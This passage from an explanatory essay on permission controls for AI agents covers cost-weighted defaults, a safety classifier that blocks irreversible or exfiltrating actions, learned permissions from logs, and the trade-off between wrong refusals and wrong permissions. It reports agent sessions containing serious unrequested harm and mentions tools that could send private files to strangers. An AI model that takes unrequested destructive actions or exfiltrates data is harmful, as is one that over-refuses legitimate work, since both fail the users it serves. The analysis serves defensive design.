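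Designers can also set different defaults for reversible and irreversible mistakes. Suppose the worst that can happen on C is a dead end, where the agent loses 2 points by turning round, while the bridges on A and D could collapse, losing it 50. The break-even probability is then 33% for C and 2% for the other two. After four trips, starting from the 10% prior, the learner permits C and forbids A and D, which matches the true constraint. No single cut-off could produce this result.

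The result is fragile, however, because a fifth trip on B would raise C's probability to 35%, and the learner would then forbid C. The improvement also comes from the designer's knowledge of dead ends and bridges, which is not in the recordings.

Anthropic's classifier makes a similar distinction. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and it lets most others through. Telling them apart requires context. For example, a command that discards changes to a program is harmless if the user has saved them elsewhere, so the classifier first gets information on whether there are unsaved changes. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For those, the user has to run the command personally or leave automatic mode.

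Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The comparison was not controlled, so differences in the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

A default can also depend on the kind of state. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh let an agent change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. A cleaning robot might be allowed to move chairs but not open windows. The agent can ask about other features, and it chooses questions that limit the most reward it could miss by not knowing the remaining answers. This approach requires the designer to divide the world into kinds whose members carry similar risks, and someone has to be available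 to answer the questions.

Broad rules about kinds can easily forbid too much. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tested this on two access policies whose written descriptions included restrictions. Those restrictions, transcribed faithfully and applied without checking, would have withheld between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant. Other rules in the policies granted 97% of the conflicting requests.

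### Permissions learned from past use

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the demonstrated-only rule with a learned measure of similarity, deriving a software agent's permissions from logs of its normal work. The program records the order in which the agent uses its tools and forbids any sequence that is not in the logs. It also groups similar inputs and turns each group into a pattern, such as a folder and file type, so the agent can open new files that resemble the old ones.

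They tested it on two applications, learning from 60 legitimate runs of each.

| Application | Legitimate runs refused | Bad inputs let through |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 5 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Computer support | 3 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Both | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |

Both overall error rates are 10%, but with only 20 bad inputs, the true rate of wrong permission could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The rate of wrong refusal excludes six legitimate requests that failed because the program blocked a mistake by the language model, such as an invented file name. Four of the eight wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four involved legitimate sequences of steps that did not appear in the logs.

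More data made some of these permissions stricter. With ten examples, the program's pattern for one tool accepted almost any text, while with 60 the pattern was much narrower. A plain list of demonstrated states can only grow as examples are added, but a program that generalises may need many examples to identify the features they share.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that designers should judge such systems by wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent. Equal error rates can do unequal harm, because legitimate requests are usually far more common than bad ones. Suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, a wrong refusal does 1 point of harm and a wrong permission does 50. With both error rates at 10%, a filter would wrongly refuse about 100 of every 1,000 runs, which does 100 points of harm, and would prevent 45 points by stopping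 90% of the bad runs. It would be worth using only if a bad run did more than about 111 points of harm, or if bad runs were more common.

Past use is also an imperfect guide to what an agent needs. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a new agent has no record, and that a tool may appear often in the logs without being necessary. Its method removes tools and checks whether the agent can still finish the task. This cut each role's permissions by 78.3% and reduced the share of the system exposed to an attack from 100% to 15.9%, while the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. The method identifies the permissions a task needs, but some of those may still be dangerous. For example, an assistant that has to email its reports needs a tool that could also send private files to a stranger.
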